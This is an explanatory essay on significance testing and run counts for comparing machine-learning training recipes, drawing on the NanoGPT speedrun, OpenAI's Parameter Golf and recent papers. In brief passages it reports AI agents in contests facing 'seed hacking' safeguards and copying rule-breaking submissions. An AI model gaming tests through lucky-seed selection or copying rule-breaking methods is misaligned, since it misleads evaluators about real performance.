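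A rival's published score is different because it would change if someone repeated the training runs behind it. Suppose the team trains only recipe B and takes A's 94.4% from a paper that reports a single run. The one-sample test gives a t-value of 4.24 and a two-sided p-value of 0.013, which is lower than the 0.017 from Welch's test even though the team now has four fewer runs.

If A's scores vary as much as B's, the standard error should be s√(1/n + 1/m), where n is the number of runs of B and m is the number of runs averaged in A's published score. With five runs of B and one of A, the standard error is 0.17 instead of 0.07. The t-value falls to 1.73, and the p-value rises to about 0.16.

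A one-sample test treats the published score as the rival recipe's true mean, and extra runs of the new recipe make this mistake worse. Suppose the two recipes have the same mean and spread, and the published score comes from one run. At the 5% level, a two-sided one-sample test gives a false positive 16% of the time with three new runs, 32% with five and 51% with ten. Each added run makes the new recipe's average more precise, so luck in the published score becomes more likely to produce a significant difference.

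In *Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis*, Koa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a stock-price forecasting system with ten seeds. The average squared error was 0.06661, with a standard deviation of 0.00054. They used a one-sample test to compare this with the second-best model's error of 0.06737, which they treated as exact. The one-sided p-value was 0.0008, and a two-sided test would only have doubled it to about 0.0017.

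Treating the rival's score as exact made a much bigger difference. If that score came from one run with the same spread, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.11. The result for the other metric, average absolute error, is more robust, with a p-value of about 0.0001 after the same adjustment. The main results table also makes the lead in squared error look nearly twice as large, because it gives the new system's best run instead of the average of all ten.

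Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, chose two-sided tests. RealGuard is a language model that detects harmful requests and responses. Liu and colleagues trained it with three seeds at each of three sizes and compared its average F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of an earlier model called GuardReasoner. They adjusted the p-values with Holm's method, which allows for the fact that they ran three tests:

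| Size (parameters) | GuardReasoner | RealGuard average | t | Two-sided p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 81.67 | 82.88 | 12.63 | 0.0062 | 0.0123 |
| 3 billion | 82.52 | 84.28 | 15.58 | 0.0041 | 0.0123 |
| 8 billion | 83.95 | 84.91 | 14.12 | 0.0050 | 0.0123 |

All three improvements are significant at the 5% level. None is significant at the 1% level, but one-sided tests would have halved the corrected p-values to about 0.006. *On Stepwise Control of Directional Errors under Independence and Some Dependence* (2016) describes a proof by Juliet Shaffer that Holm's method also limits directional errors if the tests are independent and meet some further conditions.

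Liu and colleagues state that they treated GuardReasoner's scores as fixed. If each score came from one independent run with the same run-to-run spread as RealGuard's, the t-values would be half as large and the corrected p-values would rise to about 0.048, only just significant at the 5% level.

The fixed scores are easier to defend here than in the stock-price study because RealGuard's training starts from the finished GuardReasoner models, so the tests evaluate whether the additional training improves those three particular models. Williams distinguishes comparing trained models from comparing the procedures that produce them. To show that the additional training improves GuardReasoner models in general, Liu and colleagues would need to train GuardReasoner several times and continue from each resulting model.

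## Why do some comparisons require p below 0.01?

Recipe B's lead over the baseline has a two-sided p-value of 0.017, so it is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Neither level follows from statistical theory. A stricter level produces fewer false positives but misses more real improvements unless the team adds training runs. The choice depends on how often new recipes are really better and on what happens after someone wrongly accepts one.

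### Fisher's one in twenty

The 5% convention comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), he pointed out that one value in 20 from a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from the center, and called it "convenient to take this point as a limit" for significance. He then rounded the limit to two standard deviations, which results exceed by chance about once in 22 trials.

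According to the blog post *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XXI*, the economist Francis Edgeworth used a cutoff stricter than 0.01 in 1885. His threshold equals about 2.83 standard deviations, or a two-sided p-value of about 0.005.

*On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) explains that Fisher could accept a lenient cutoff because he knew that if someone wrongly reported a better crop yield, others would soon try to repeat the result and drop the idea when they failed. Overlooking a useful innovation was the worse mistake. In 1926 he wrote that researchers should treat a finding as settled only when a sound experiment "rarely fails to give this level of significance", so a single p-value below 0.05 was a reason to repeat the experiment.

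A machine-learning team can use a threshold of 0.05 in the same way if it will retrain every promising recipe anyway. If nobody repeats the experiment, the first test is the only protection against false positives.

### How many significant gains are false?

At the 5% level, useless changes can account for far more than 5% of the significant results. Suppose researchers test 1,000 changes to a baseline recipe, of which 100 help and 900 make no difference. Each test is two-sided at the 5% level, with 80% power for the changes that help.

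1. Of the 100 changes that help, 80 produce a significant gain.
2. Of the 900 useless changes, 5% give a significant result, which makes 45. Chance favors neither direction, so half of these, 22.5 on average, are gains. The others look like losses, and the researchers discard those changes anyway.
3. The researchers therefore see 102.5 significant gains, of which 22.5, or 22%, are false.

At the 1% level, the useless changes produce only 4.5 significant gains. If the power stays at 80%, the false share falls to 4.5 / 84.5, or about 5%. In general,

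false share = (1 − h) · α/2 / [(1 − h) · α/2 + h · P]

where h is the share of changes that help, α is the significance level and P is the power.

Keeping the power at 80% with the 0.01 threshold takes about 50% more runs. With the original number of runs, the power would fall to about 59%. The false share would be only 7%, but the researchers would miss 41 of the 100 useful changes instead of 20. With a one-sided test at the 1% level, nine useless changes would pass instead of 4.5, and the false share would be about 10% at 80% power.

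The result is sensitive to the assumption that one change in ten helps:

| Changes that help | False share at 0.05 | False share at 0.01 | False share at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 22% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 37% | 11% | 6% |
| 1% | 76% | 38% | 24% |

A team that tests well-founded ideas on a crude baseline may be near the top of the table, where a threshold of 0.05 is good enough. Changes to a highly tuned recipe probably belong further down. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), for example, AI agents had to propose new ideas for the optimizer of a small language model that many people had already tuned, and none beat the baseline.

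The calculation also assumes that each test has its stated false-positive rate, that researchers test each change once, and that unhelpful changes have no effect. If some are harmful, a smaller share of significant gains is false, because a harmful change rarely produces a significant gain. The share is larger if researchers retest failed changes until one passes. It is also larger if a test's actual false-positive rate is above its stated rate, which is why Colas and colleagues suggested a level of 0.01 for Welch's test when scores may not follow a bell curve.

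### A lower cutoff for everyone, or one for each study?

A similar calculation led Benjamin, Berger and 70 colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, to propose a cutoff of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries across science. They recommended calling results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". They estimated that in psychology, about one tested effect is real for every ten that are not. At the 5% level, at least a third of significant findings would then be false, even with perfect power. At 0.005, the minimum would be about 5%. Keeping the power at 80% with the stricter cutoff would take about 70% more data.

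Their shares are higher than those in the table because they include significant results in both directions. For 1,000 changes of which 100 help, their formula gives 36% at the 5% level and 10% at the 1% level. For a team that adopts only improvements, the relevant figures are 22% and 5%, because it can ignore the false losses.

Benjamin and colleagues also looked at results close to the cutoff, which are weaker evidence than significant results as a whole. They used the *Bayes factor*, the number of times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. A p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2.5 to 3.4, and a p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a Bayes factor between 14 and 26. The same methods give a Bayes factor of about 8 to 14 for a p-value of 0.01.

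These figures allow for effects in both directions. They roughly double for a gain if a change can only help or do nothing. If one change in ten helps, a gain with a p-value of exactly 0.05 is therefore still more likely to be false than real. With a p-value of 0.01, the odds are about two or three to one that the gain is real.

Replication projects offered some support for the lower cutoff. In psychology, 50% of findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85% and 44%, but they came from only 16 studies.

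*Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018) replied that no single cutoff suits every study. It pointed out that the difference in psychology had a p-value of 0.015, which is only "suggestive" under the proposed standard. Some researchers may also have adjusted their analyses until the p-value fell just below 0.05, which would make results in that range less reliable for a reason unrelated to the cutoff. With a fixed budget, larger original studies also leave less money for replications.

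Lakens and colleagues objected to the estimate of one real effect in ten by asking whether it describes the hypotheses of all science, of one field or of one researcher. Their objection is particularly relevant to machine learning, because a hyperparameter search and a test of one carefully chosen idea will have very different success rates, and a team can only guess at its own. The table shows how much a wrong guess matters.

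"Justify Your Alpha" recommended that researchers choose and justify the significance level before collecting data, by weighing the harm from false positives against the harm from false negatives. Fisher took a similar view late in his career, writing that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" for all circumstances. A team that trains models could justify its level briefly by stating how many runs it can do, how easily it could undo a wrong decision and how many later experiments will build on the result.

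Even so, a common cutoff is useful in a public contest, because entrants who chose their own would have a reason to choose a lenient one.

### The rule in the NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 or lower on a fixed collection of web text. The loss, measured in *nats*, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word). A loss of 3.28 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 27.

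The contest's repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*, had three rules for new records in late 2025:

- Entrants must not change the stream of training or validation text, although they can change the batch size and sequence length.
- The mean validation loss must be at most 3.28. Entrants must provide enough run logs to show this at p < 0.01. Submissions that only make the computation faster, without touching the machine learning, don't have to meet the statistical requirement.
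- Entrants must not use certain extra compiler settings, which can save a few seconds of training but make the preparation take more than half an hour.

The organizers fixed the target in advance, so a one-sided, one-sample t-test fits the second rule. Its null hypothesis is that the recipe's true mean loss is at least 3.28. Suppose a submission's runs average 3.2785, which is 0.0015 below the target, with a standard deviation of 0.0014, a realistic value for this contest.

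With eight runs, the standard error is 0.0014 / √8, or about 0.00049, so the average is 3.03 standard errors below the target. The threshold for seven degrees of freedom is 3.00, so the submission passes with a p-value of 0.0096. With seven runs and the same average and spread, the average is 2.83 standard errors below the target. The threshold rises to 3.14 because there is one fewer degree of freedom, and the submission fails with a p-value of 0.015.

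The number of runs needed depends heavily on how far the average loss is below the target. An average of 3.2770 would pass with five runs, but one of 3.2795 would need 46. Entrants have a reason to stay close to the target, since they can use any margin below it to shorten training.

The p-value applies only to the loss. The repository lists a record of 2.483 minutes followed by one of 2.476, a difference of less than half a second. The rule requires strong evidence that the faster recipe still reaches a loss of 3.28, however little time it saves.

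### The required margin in Parameter Golf

OpenAI's 2026 Parameter Golf contest used the same cutoff and also required a minimum gain. Entrants competed for the lowest loss on the same kind of web text, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. The model and its training code had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100s.

A new record had to beat the current one by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show a gain of that size at p < 0.01. Such a gain raises the typical probability of the correct token by about half a percent. As in the speedrun, changes that only sped up the computation needed no statistical evidence.

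The margin changes the null hypothesis. Instead of asking whether the gain is above zero, the test asks whether it is above 0.005:

t = (average gain − 0.005) / standard error

If the spread is again 0.0014 nats and we treat the current record as exact, an entrant would need an average gain of about 0.0073 nats to pass with five runs, or about 0.0062 with ten. An average gain of exactly 0.005 gives a t-value of zero and fails with any number of runs.

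Without the margin, a real but tiny gain could count as a record, because it will pass any p-value cutoff if the entrant adds enough runs. A useless change with lucky scores could also count. OpenAI received more than 2,000 submissions. If 2,000 useless changes had each been tested for any gain at the 1% level, about 20 would have passed.

A useless change would almost never meet the margin by luck alone. The average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.0006 nats, so the change would have to appear better than it is by at least eight standard errors. Even if the current record were also an average of five runs with the same variation, the margin would be between five and six standard errors of the difference.

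This protection depends on entrants submitting all their runs. Someone who trained the existing record with 1,000 seeds and submitted only the best five would lower the average loss by about 0.004 nats without improving anything. The five scores would also be close together, so the test would underestimate the spread. OpenAI allowed entrants to tune settings over many runs but warned that searching for lucky seeds was against the spirit of the contest and could lead to disqualification. The contest's staff also reproduced each submission on the record leaderboard, and a recipe chosen for its lucky seeds would tend to do worse when someone retrains it with new ones. (Selecting the best of many different changes causes a related problem, even when every run is reported.)

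### When a false record becomes the next baseline

A false positive in an isolated study misleads its readers. In a contest, it also affects later entrants, because they usually start from the current record. They inherit the useless change, and if the record's score was lucky, they have to beat a result that the recipe doesn't normally achieve. An entrant with a small real gain may then fail to beat it.

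Something similar happened in the speedrun, but with an untested change instead of a lucky result. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, retimed record 21 with a newer version of the training software. He also changed some constants that control how the program converts part of the model to a less precise number format. He expected a slight improvement but didn't test for it. Records 22 to 25 built on this version and only made the computation faster, so none of them had to meet the statistical requirement.

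The holder of record 24 then ran the tests anyway. Records 23 and 24 turned out to have a mean loss of about 3.281, slightly above the target of 3.28, and records 22 and 25 very probably did too. Single runs could easily have hidden this, because with a spread of 0.0014, about one run in four of such a recipe would reach the target.

Jordan thought his own change was the most likely cause and that reversing it would probably fix all four records. He left the records in place, and record 26 brought the loss back below the target. Because of the exemption, nobody had checked the version the entrants started from. The exemption had seemed safe because faster code should not affect the loss.

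Prime Intellect had AI agents work on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Results had to pass a statistical test to prevent what the company calls "seed hacking". Over about 10,000 runs, the agents kept adding components to their recipes and seldom tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had them remove one component at a time from one of the best recipes and readjust some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, because some components were making the recipe worse.

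Some of these may not have been false positives. A component can help at first and become harmful after other parts of the recipe change. In either case, testing only the finished recipe would not have shown which parts were useful.

Bad ideas can also spread before anyone reviews them. OpenAI reports that when a rule-breaking submission got an unusually good score, other entrants' AI agents sometimes copied the idea and developed it further. A p-value could not have stopped this, since the scores may have been repeatable, but the copying suggests that a lucky result could spread quickly in the same way.

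### What a strict cutoff costs

The main objection to a strict cutoff is that it rejects many real gains, especially small ones, and that entrants with more computing power can avoid this by adding runs. For example, a speedrun recipe with a true mean loss of 3.2790 and a spread of 0.0014 meets the target, but has only about an 11% chance of passing at p < 0.01 with five runs. With 20 runs, the chance is about 74%. If two entrants submitted this same recipe, the one who could pay for 20 runs instead of five would be much more likely to get the record.

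Adding runs would help more than loosening the cutoff. With five runs and a cutoff of p < 0.05, the recipe would have about a 38% chance of passing the test. Fisher warned in 1925 that small effects escape notice when there are too few data, and that "no lowering of the standard of significance would meet this difficulty".

Whether a strict cutoff is practical also depends on how long each run takes. At the speedrun's late-2025 pace of about 2 minutes and 20 seconds, eight runs take less than 20 minutes of training time. Eight runs of a recipe that takes a week would take two months on the same hardware. Some tests can't reach p < 0.01 with few runs. An exact two-sided permutation test needs at least five runs of each recipe, because with four the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029.

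Organizers can reduce the advantage of wealthy entrants by paying for runs. In Parameter Golf, the cloud provider Runpod contributed $1 million of computing, and OpenAI says this made the contest accessible to more people.

A required margin is harder on small gains than a p-value cutoff is. With enough runs, a true gain of 0.002 nats could pass the cutoff, but it could never be a legitimate Parameter Golf record. Entrants could still combine several small gains in one submission, and one of the submissions that OpenAI singled out for praise combined improvements from at least two earlier ones. However, testing the improvements together doesn't show whether each one contributes.

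Teams outside a contest can follow Fisher's approach and repeat only the promising experiments. In the example with 1,000 changes, the first round at the 5% level produced 80 real gains and 22.5 false ones. If the team retests these 102.5 changes with new runs at the same level and power, about 64 real gains and 0.6 false ones will remain. The false share is then below 1%, compared with 5% for a single round at the 1% level. The second round adds about 10% to the number of runs, while a single round at the 1% level would add about 50%. However, the team keeps only 64 of the 80 real gains.

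## How many training runs does a comparison need?

Five runs of each recipe were enough for a significant result because B's lead of 0.30 points was almost twice the run-to-run spread of 0.16. If B's true advantage had been 0.10 points, the team would have detected it only about 14% of the time with five runs of each. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how small a difference the team wants to detect, compared with the spread.

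### The formula for runs per recipe

Suppose both recipes have the same spread σ and the team trains n models with each. The gap between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant if the gap exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap varies around the true difference δ, so if δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would detect it only half the time. For 80% power, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center:

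δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the usual formula for planning a comparison of two averages:

n = 2 (σ/δ)² (z for the level + z for the power)²

*Statistical primer*, a guide to such calculations, lists z-values of 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, 2.576 for one at the 1% level, 0.842 for 80% power and 1.282 for 90% power. At the 5% level and 80% power, n is about 16 (σ/δ)², so halving the difference δ quadruples the number of runs needed.

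For a difference equal to the spread, the formula gives 16 runs of each recipe. This is slightly too low because the formula uses the bell curve, as if the team knew the true spread. A biostatistics handout from Binghamton University describes a correction that replaces the z-values with values from the t-distribution with 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom and recalculates n until it stops changing, which raises the answer to 17. The correction matters more for a difference of twice the spread, where it raises the answer from four runs to six.

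| True difference | Formula, 5% level | Corrected, 5% level | Corrected, 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the spread | 63 | 64 | 96 |
| Equal to the spread | 16 | 17 | 26 |
| Twice the spread | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Three times the spread | 2 | 4 | 5 |

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends an exact calculation for groups smaller than about 30, and almost every comparison of training recipes has fewer runs per recipe than that.

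The team would need about 40 runs of each recipe for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.10 points. Requirements this large are common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, uses a spread of 5 percentage points. At that spread, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per recipe, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99, which is more than almost anybody runs, according to the guide.

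Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the approximation n ≈ 8 (s/δ)² for paired runs, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and δ is the gain to detect. In the team's five seed pairs, s was 0.10. To detect a gain of 0.10 points, the formula gives eight pairs and an exact calculation gives ten, compared with about 40 unpaired runs of each recipe. The reduction is this large only because the two recipes' scores had a correlation of 0.8.

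Krishnamachari also suggests ten seeds as a practical minimum. With ten unpaired runs of each recipe, a test has 80% power to detect a difference of about 1.3 times the spread. That may be far more or far less sensitive than the team needs, so a fixed minimum can't replace the calculation.

A team with a fixed budget can use the formula in reverse to find the smallest difference it is likely to detect. With three runs of each recipe, that difference is about three times the spread. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports these limits for six comparisons, each with three seed pairs. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the limits range from 7.8 to 36.4 percentage points. After a correction for running six tests, they range from 19.3 to 89.7 points, so some of the comparisons could detect only very large improvements.

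Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, trained every model with three seeds and called a difference significant if it exceeded twice the pooled standard deviation. With three runs on each side, this corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. They warn that three seeds can establish the absence of a large effect, "not the absence of an effect". (Showing that two recipes are equal for practical purposes needs a different calculation.)

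### The smallest p-value that a test can reach

Some tests can't reach significance with only a few runs, however large the difference. Even if every run of B beats every run of A, a two-sided exact permutation test counts the actual split of the scores and its mirror image as equally extreme. With n runs of each recipe, the lowest possible p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n scores out of 2n. With n pairs of runs matched by seed, it is 2/2ⁿ.

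| Runs of each recipe | Lowest p, unpaired | Lowest p, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.00016 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0020 |

The Mann–Whitney test has the same limits as the unpaired permutation test. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks paired differences by size, then compares the positive ones with the negative ones. It has the same limits as the paired permutation test.

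A team that can do only four or five runs may therefore do better without shared seeds when using one of these tests. But a test that can reach 0.05 may still have little power. With four unpaired runs of each recipe, the permutation test is significant at the 5% level only if the two groups don't overlap. If the true difference is twice the spread, this happens about half the time. A t-test on the same runs would detect the difference about two-thirds of the time.

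Researchers deal with these limits in different ways. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) used five paired seeds and chose the paired t-test because the Wilcoxon test could not have given a p-value as low as 0.05. The t-test has no minimum p-value, but five differences are too few to properly check its assumption that the differences are normally distributed. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) used four matched seeds, listed all four results for each setting, and used intervals only to describe them, without claiming significance.

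In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026), a new image-recognition system beat most of its rivals on all ten paired seeds. The Wilcoxon test gave each of these comparisons the same p-value, 0.00195, whether the lead was small or large. According to the paper, winning on all ten seeds is more informative than the p-value.

Correcting for multiple tests makes the limits stricter. *GraphNetz* (2026), a toolkit for comparing networks that learn from connected data, compares four models in pairs, which takes six tests. With five seeds, the lowest possible Wilcoxon p-value is 0.0625, which Holm's correction multiplies by six to give 0.375. The Wilcoxon test could therefore never detect a significant difference in this setup with five seeds, yet *GraphNetz* still recommends it as the default for small samples. The toolkit's own demonstration used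 ten seeds.

### Power calculations for real experiments

Colas and colleagues introduced many reinforcement-learning researchers to power calculations in 2018, when papers in the field often used five runs or fewer. They compared two ways of making a simulated running robot explore. With five runs of each method, the average rewards were 3,523 and 4,905, but the spread was so large that Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.10. They calculated that a test with five runs of each method would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time, and one with ten runs of each would miss it 19% of the time. They then trained ten models with each method and found a significant difference.

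They calculated power for a one-sided test, although the p-value of 0.10 is two-sided. A two-sided test would miss the difference about 64% of the time with five runs and 31% with ten, and would need 13 runs for 80% power. They also planned for the difference they had just observed, which could be far from the true one. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change the team's decision.

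*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) used simulation to explain a failed test. With five seeds, a Mann–Whitney test found no significant difference between a new training method and four baselines. The researchers drew artificial experiments from the five observed results and multiplied the baselines' worst-case results by 1.5. The test detected this difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15. With 15 real seeds, the new method differed from every baseline at p < 0.002. The simulated power is probably somewhat too high because resampling five values tends to understate their spread. (Adding runs until a test succeeds also raises the false-positive rate.)

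The number of runs needed can vary greatly between metrics, even for the same models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model on 460 hours of audio with six seeds and measured how unequally it served different groups of speakers. One metric was the highest group error rate divided by the lowest. They estimated that detecting a change of 0.5 in this ratio at the 5% level with 80% power would take three runs per configuration for gender, five for ethnicity and 94 for accent. For another measure of inequality between ethnic groups, they estimated that one run would be enough.

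Testing only on recordings similar to the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the six models' word error rates differed there by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points.

The smallest estimates are too low because the formula behind them omits the small-sample correction. A t-test can't use one run per configuration, since a single score gives no information about the spread. The correction raises the estimate for inequality between ethnic groups from one run to three. Ginjala and colleagues say that their largest estimate, 94, means "more than anyone will train" and that all their estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

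### Why a few runs give a poor estimate of the spread

Every power calculation needs a value for the spread, which usually comes from a small pilot experiment. If the scores follow a bell curve, statistical theory gives a 95% interval for the true spread. The number of runs depends on the square of the spread, so its interval is much wider:

| Pilot runs | True spread ÷ estimate | Runs needed ÷ estimate |
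|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.27 to 40 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 6 | 0.62 to 2.5 | 0.39 to 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.58 to 2.1 |

Ginjala and colleagues' estimate of 94 runs came from six seeds, so the true requirement could be anywhere from about 37 to about 560.

Underestimating the spread is the more harmful mistake, because the team then does too few runs. Colas and colleagues considered a pilot of five runs that gives a spread of 0.6 when the true value is 1. To detect a difference of 0.9, the team would plan seven runs of each algorithm instead of 17, and its one-sided test would have slightly less than 50% power instead of the intended 80%. Colas and colleagues recommended at least 20 pilot runs and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation requires. That is sensible when each run takes little compute, but many teams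 don't have enough compute for 20 runs in an entire comparison.

A team that compares many recipes can combine their spreads instead. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained 16 versions of a small language model, one of them five times and the others twice. Two runs give a very poor estimate of the spread for any one version, but all the repeats together provided 19 degrees of freedom, as many as 20 runs of a single recipe. The pooled spread was 0.0036 nats. Before the repeats, the researchers had estimated the noise by assuming that most of the changes they tested had no effect. That method gave a standard error of 0.0102 nats for an effect, more than five times the value implied by the repeated runs.

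Pooling assumes that all the recipes have the same spread. *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests how well AI models count objects in pictures, shows what can go wrong. It ran each of 18 combinations of model and test condition three times and calculated a pooled spread of 0.70 percentage points, but the individual values ranged from 0.19 to 2.47. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the highest value. The pooled spread is therefore too low for the noisiest model, and the paper warns against relying on a single run of it. (*DecoyCount* repeated the evaluation of finished models, not their training, but the calculation is the same.)

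### When each model is trained only once

Large models are often too expensive to train repeatedly. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) used three to five seeds for some of its models with up to 64 million parameters and one to three for those with 163 or 431 million. Most of its experiments on 7-billion-parameter models had two or three runs, but one had a single run.

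A team can still compare two single runs if it knows the spread from elsewhere. The difference between two independent runs of the same recipe has a variance of 2σ² and therefore a standard deviation of σ√2. On a bell curve, 95% of such differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, so two single runs differ significantly at the 5% level only if the gap is at least

1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

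The threshold is 0.47 points for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, which has a spread of 0.17 points, and 1.7 points for ResNet-56, which has a spread of 0.61 points.

The threshold limits false positives but gives little power. If the true difference is 2.77σ, the observed difference will exceed the threshold only half the time, and 80% power requires a true difference of almost 4σ. Extra baseline runs help if only the new recipe takes a lot of compute. With ten baseline runs and one new run, the threshold for a known spread falls to about 2.06σ.

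The threshold has to be higher if the spread is itself an estimate. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured the noise in tests of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break down a language model's internal signals into simpler features. Chanin scored the same trained autoencoder five times on each test, with different seeds. Because the standard deviation s came from only five scores, Chanin replaced 1.96 with 2.78, the value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which raised the threshold to 3.93s. On one of the noisier tests, two autoencoders had to differ by 0.086, compared with about 0.061 if the spread had been known.

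Chanin also gives thresholds of 1.6s for the average of three scores and 1.0s for the average of five. These seem to be wrong, because Chanin's own formula gives about 2.3s and 1.5s.

These thresholds cover only the noise in scoring, and retraining adds more. When Chanin trained four similar kinds of autoencoder with three seeds each, the top-scoring kind was different for every seed on nine of the measures. With only one training run of each kind, the choice of winner would have been largely luck.

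Other researchers use looser thresholds. Ginjala and colleagues multiplied their spreads by 2.77, although the spreads came from six runs. This gives a threshold of 0.30 on their main measure of inequality, where Chanin's method would give about 0.39. *ε-SegFormer* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in microscope images, treated any difference above 0.009 between single runs as real. That is only one standard error, and two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The paper acknowledges that two standard errors would be 0.018.

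### Borrowing the spread from smaller models

When a model is trained only once, researchers often estimate the spread of its scores from repeated runs of a smaller version. *ReScraper* (2026), which evaluates a method for cleaning web text before training, describes this as common practice. It trained a 400-million-parameter model with five seeds on text from its own method and with five seeds on text from a rival. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with spreads of about 0.004, and Welch's test gave p < 0.001. This is good evidence for models of that size, but it helps in judging the larger models only if their scores vary by a similar amount from seed to seed.

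The spread between seeds is sometimes more stable as a percentage of the average score than in absolute terms. Dufour and colleagues trained image generators of several sizes with ten seeds each and measured image quality by FID, a score where lower is better. At every size and stage of training, the spread was about 1% to 2% of the average score, with a median of 1.3%. A researcher working with the same family of models could use that median to require that single runs differ by at least about 3.6%. Using a small model's spread in FID points would give the wrong threshold for a larger model with a better score.

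However, a spread estimated in one training setup can be wrong for another, even when the model is the same size. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the spread of a 50-million-parameter language model was up to three times larger with higher learning rates or smaller batches. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their training data from 460 to 960 hours and made it more varied, the estimated number of runs needed for one ethnicity measure fell from five to one. They conclude that researchers should estimate the spread separately for each training setup.

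The shape of the distribution can change with model size too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models tested on longer inputs than they had seen in training. At some sizes, scores from different seeds formed two clusters, one high and one low. If a smaller model nearly always fails such a task, its scores will have a small spread, but that spread can't be used to predict how much a larger model will vary once it succeeds on some seeds. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was generally very consistent across seeds and sizes, but they also found outlier runs, which a pilot of three to five runs could easily miss.

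Some teams repeat only part of the training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% through training and finished it three times with different data. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Complete runs would probably vary more, since these three models shared their initial weights and the first 90% of their data.

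*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring the variation between the last few saved versions of a model from a single run instead, which requires no extra training. But these versions share most of their training history, so the variation between them won't show whether one run ends up consistently better than another.

### A single-run claim that failed

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, tried to correct the mistakes of an AI agent that uses screenshots to operate websites. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the agent never clicked the filter for remote work because it wrongly treated the filter as already on. After further training, it still didn't make the correct click in any of 14 cases. An early draft of the paper concluded that training could not fix this kind of mistake. Sahu and Pandey call this conclusion their "most distinctive claim".

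They then repeated the training with five seeds and tested the agents on new screenshots. The agents made the right click 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the time. The average was 53%, up from 5% before training, so Sahu and Pandey withdrew the claim. They consider the original result an unlucky draw from a highly variable process. Chance may not be the whole explanation, because the five agents' rates were much closer together on the training screenshots, averaging 36% with a standard deviation of 10 points.

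The scores from ten runs appeared to form two clusters, one near 9% and one near 80%. The evidence for two clusters is fairly weak (p = 0.07), and it was weaker with only five runs (p = 0.38). Three of the ten runs scored below 10%. If 30% of runs fail this way, five runs will include no failures about 17% of the time, and it takes nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The number of runs Sahu and Pandey needed depended on the claim. They estimate that five or fewer are enough to show that training helps at all, because the agent almost never made the right click before training. Comparing two kinds of correction takes many more runs. Training the agent to click the correct field on another site worked 71% of the time on average, 18 percentage points more than training it on the remote-work filter. With spreads of 26 and 35 points, it would take about 46 runs of each to show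 that a difference of this size is real, so they did not rank the two.

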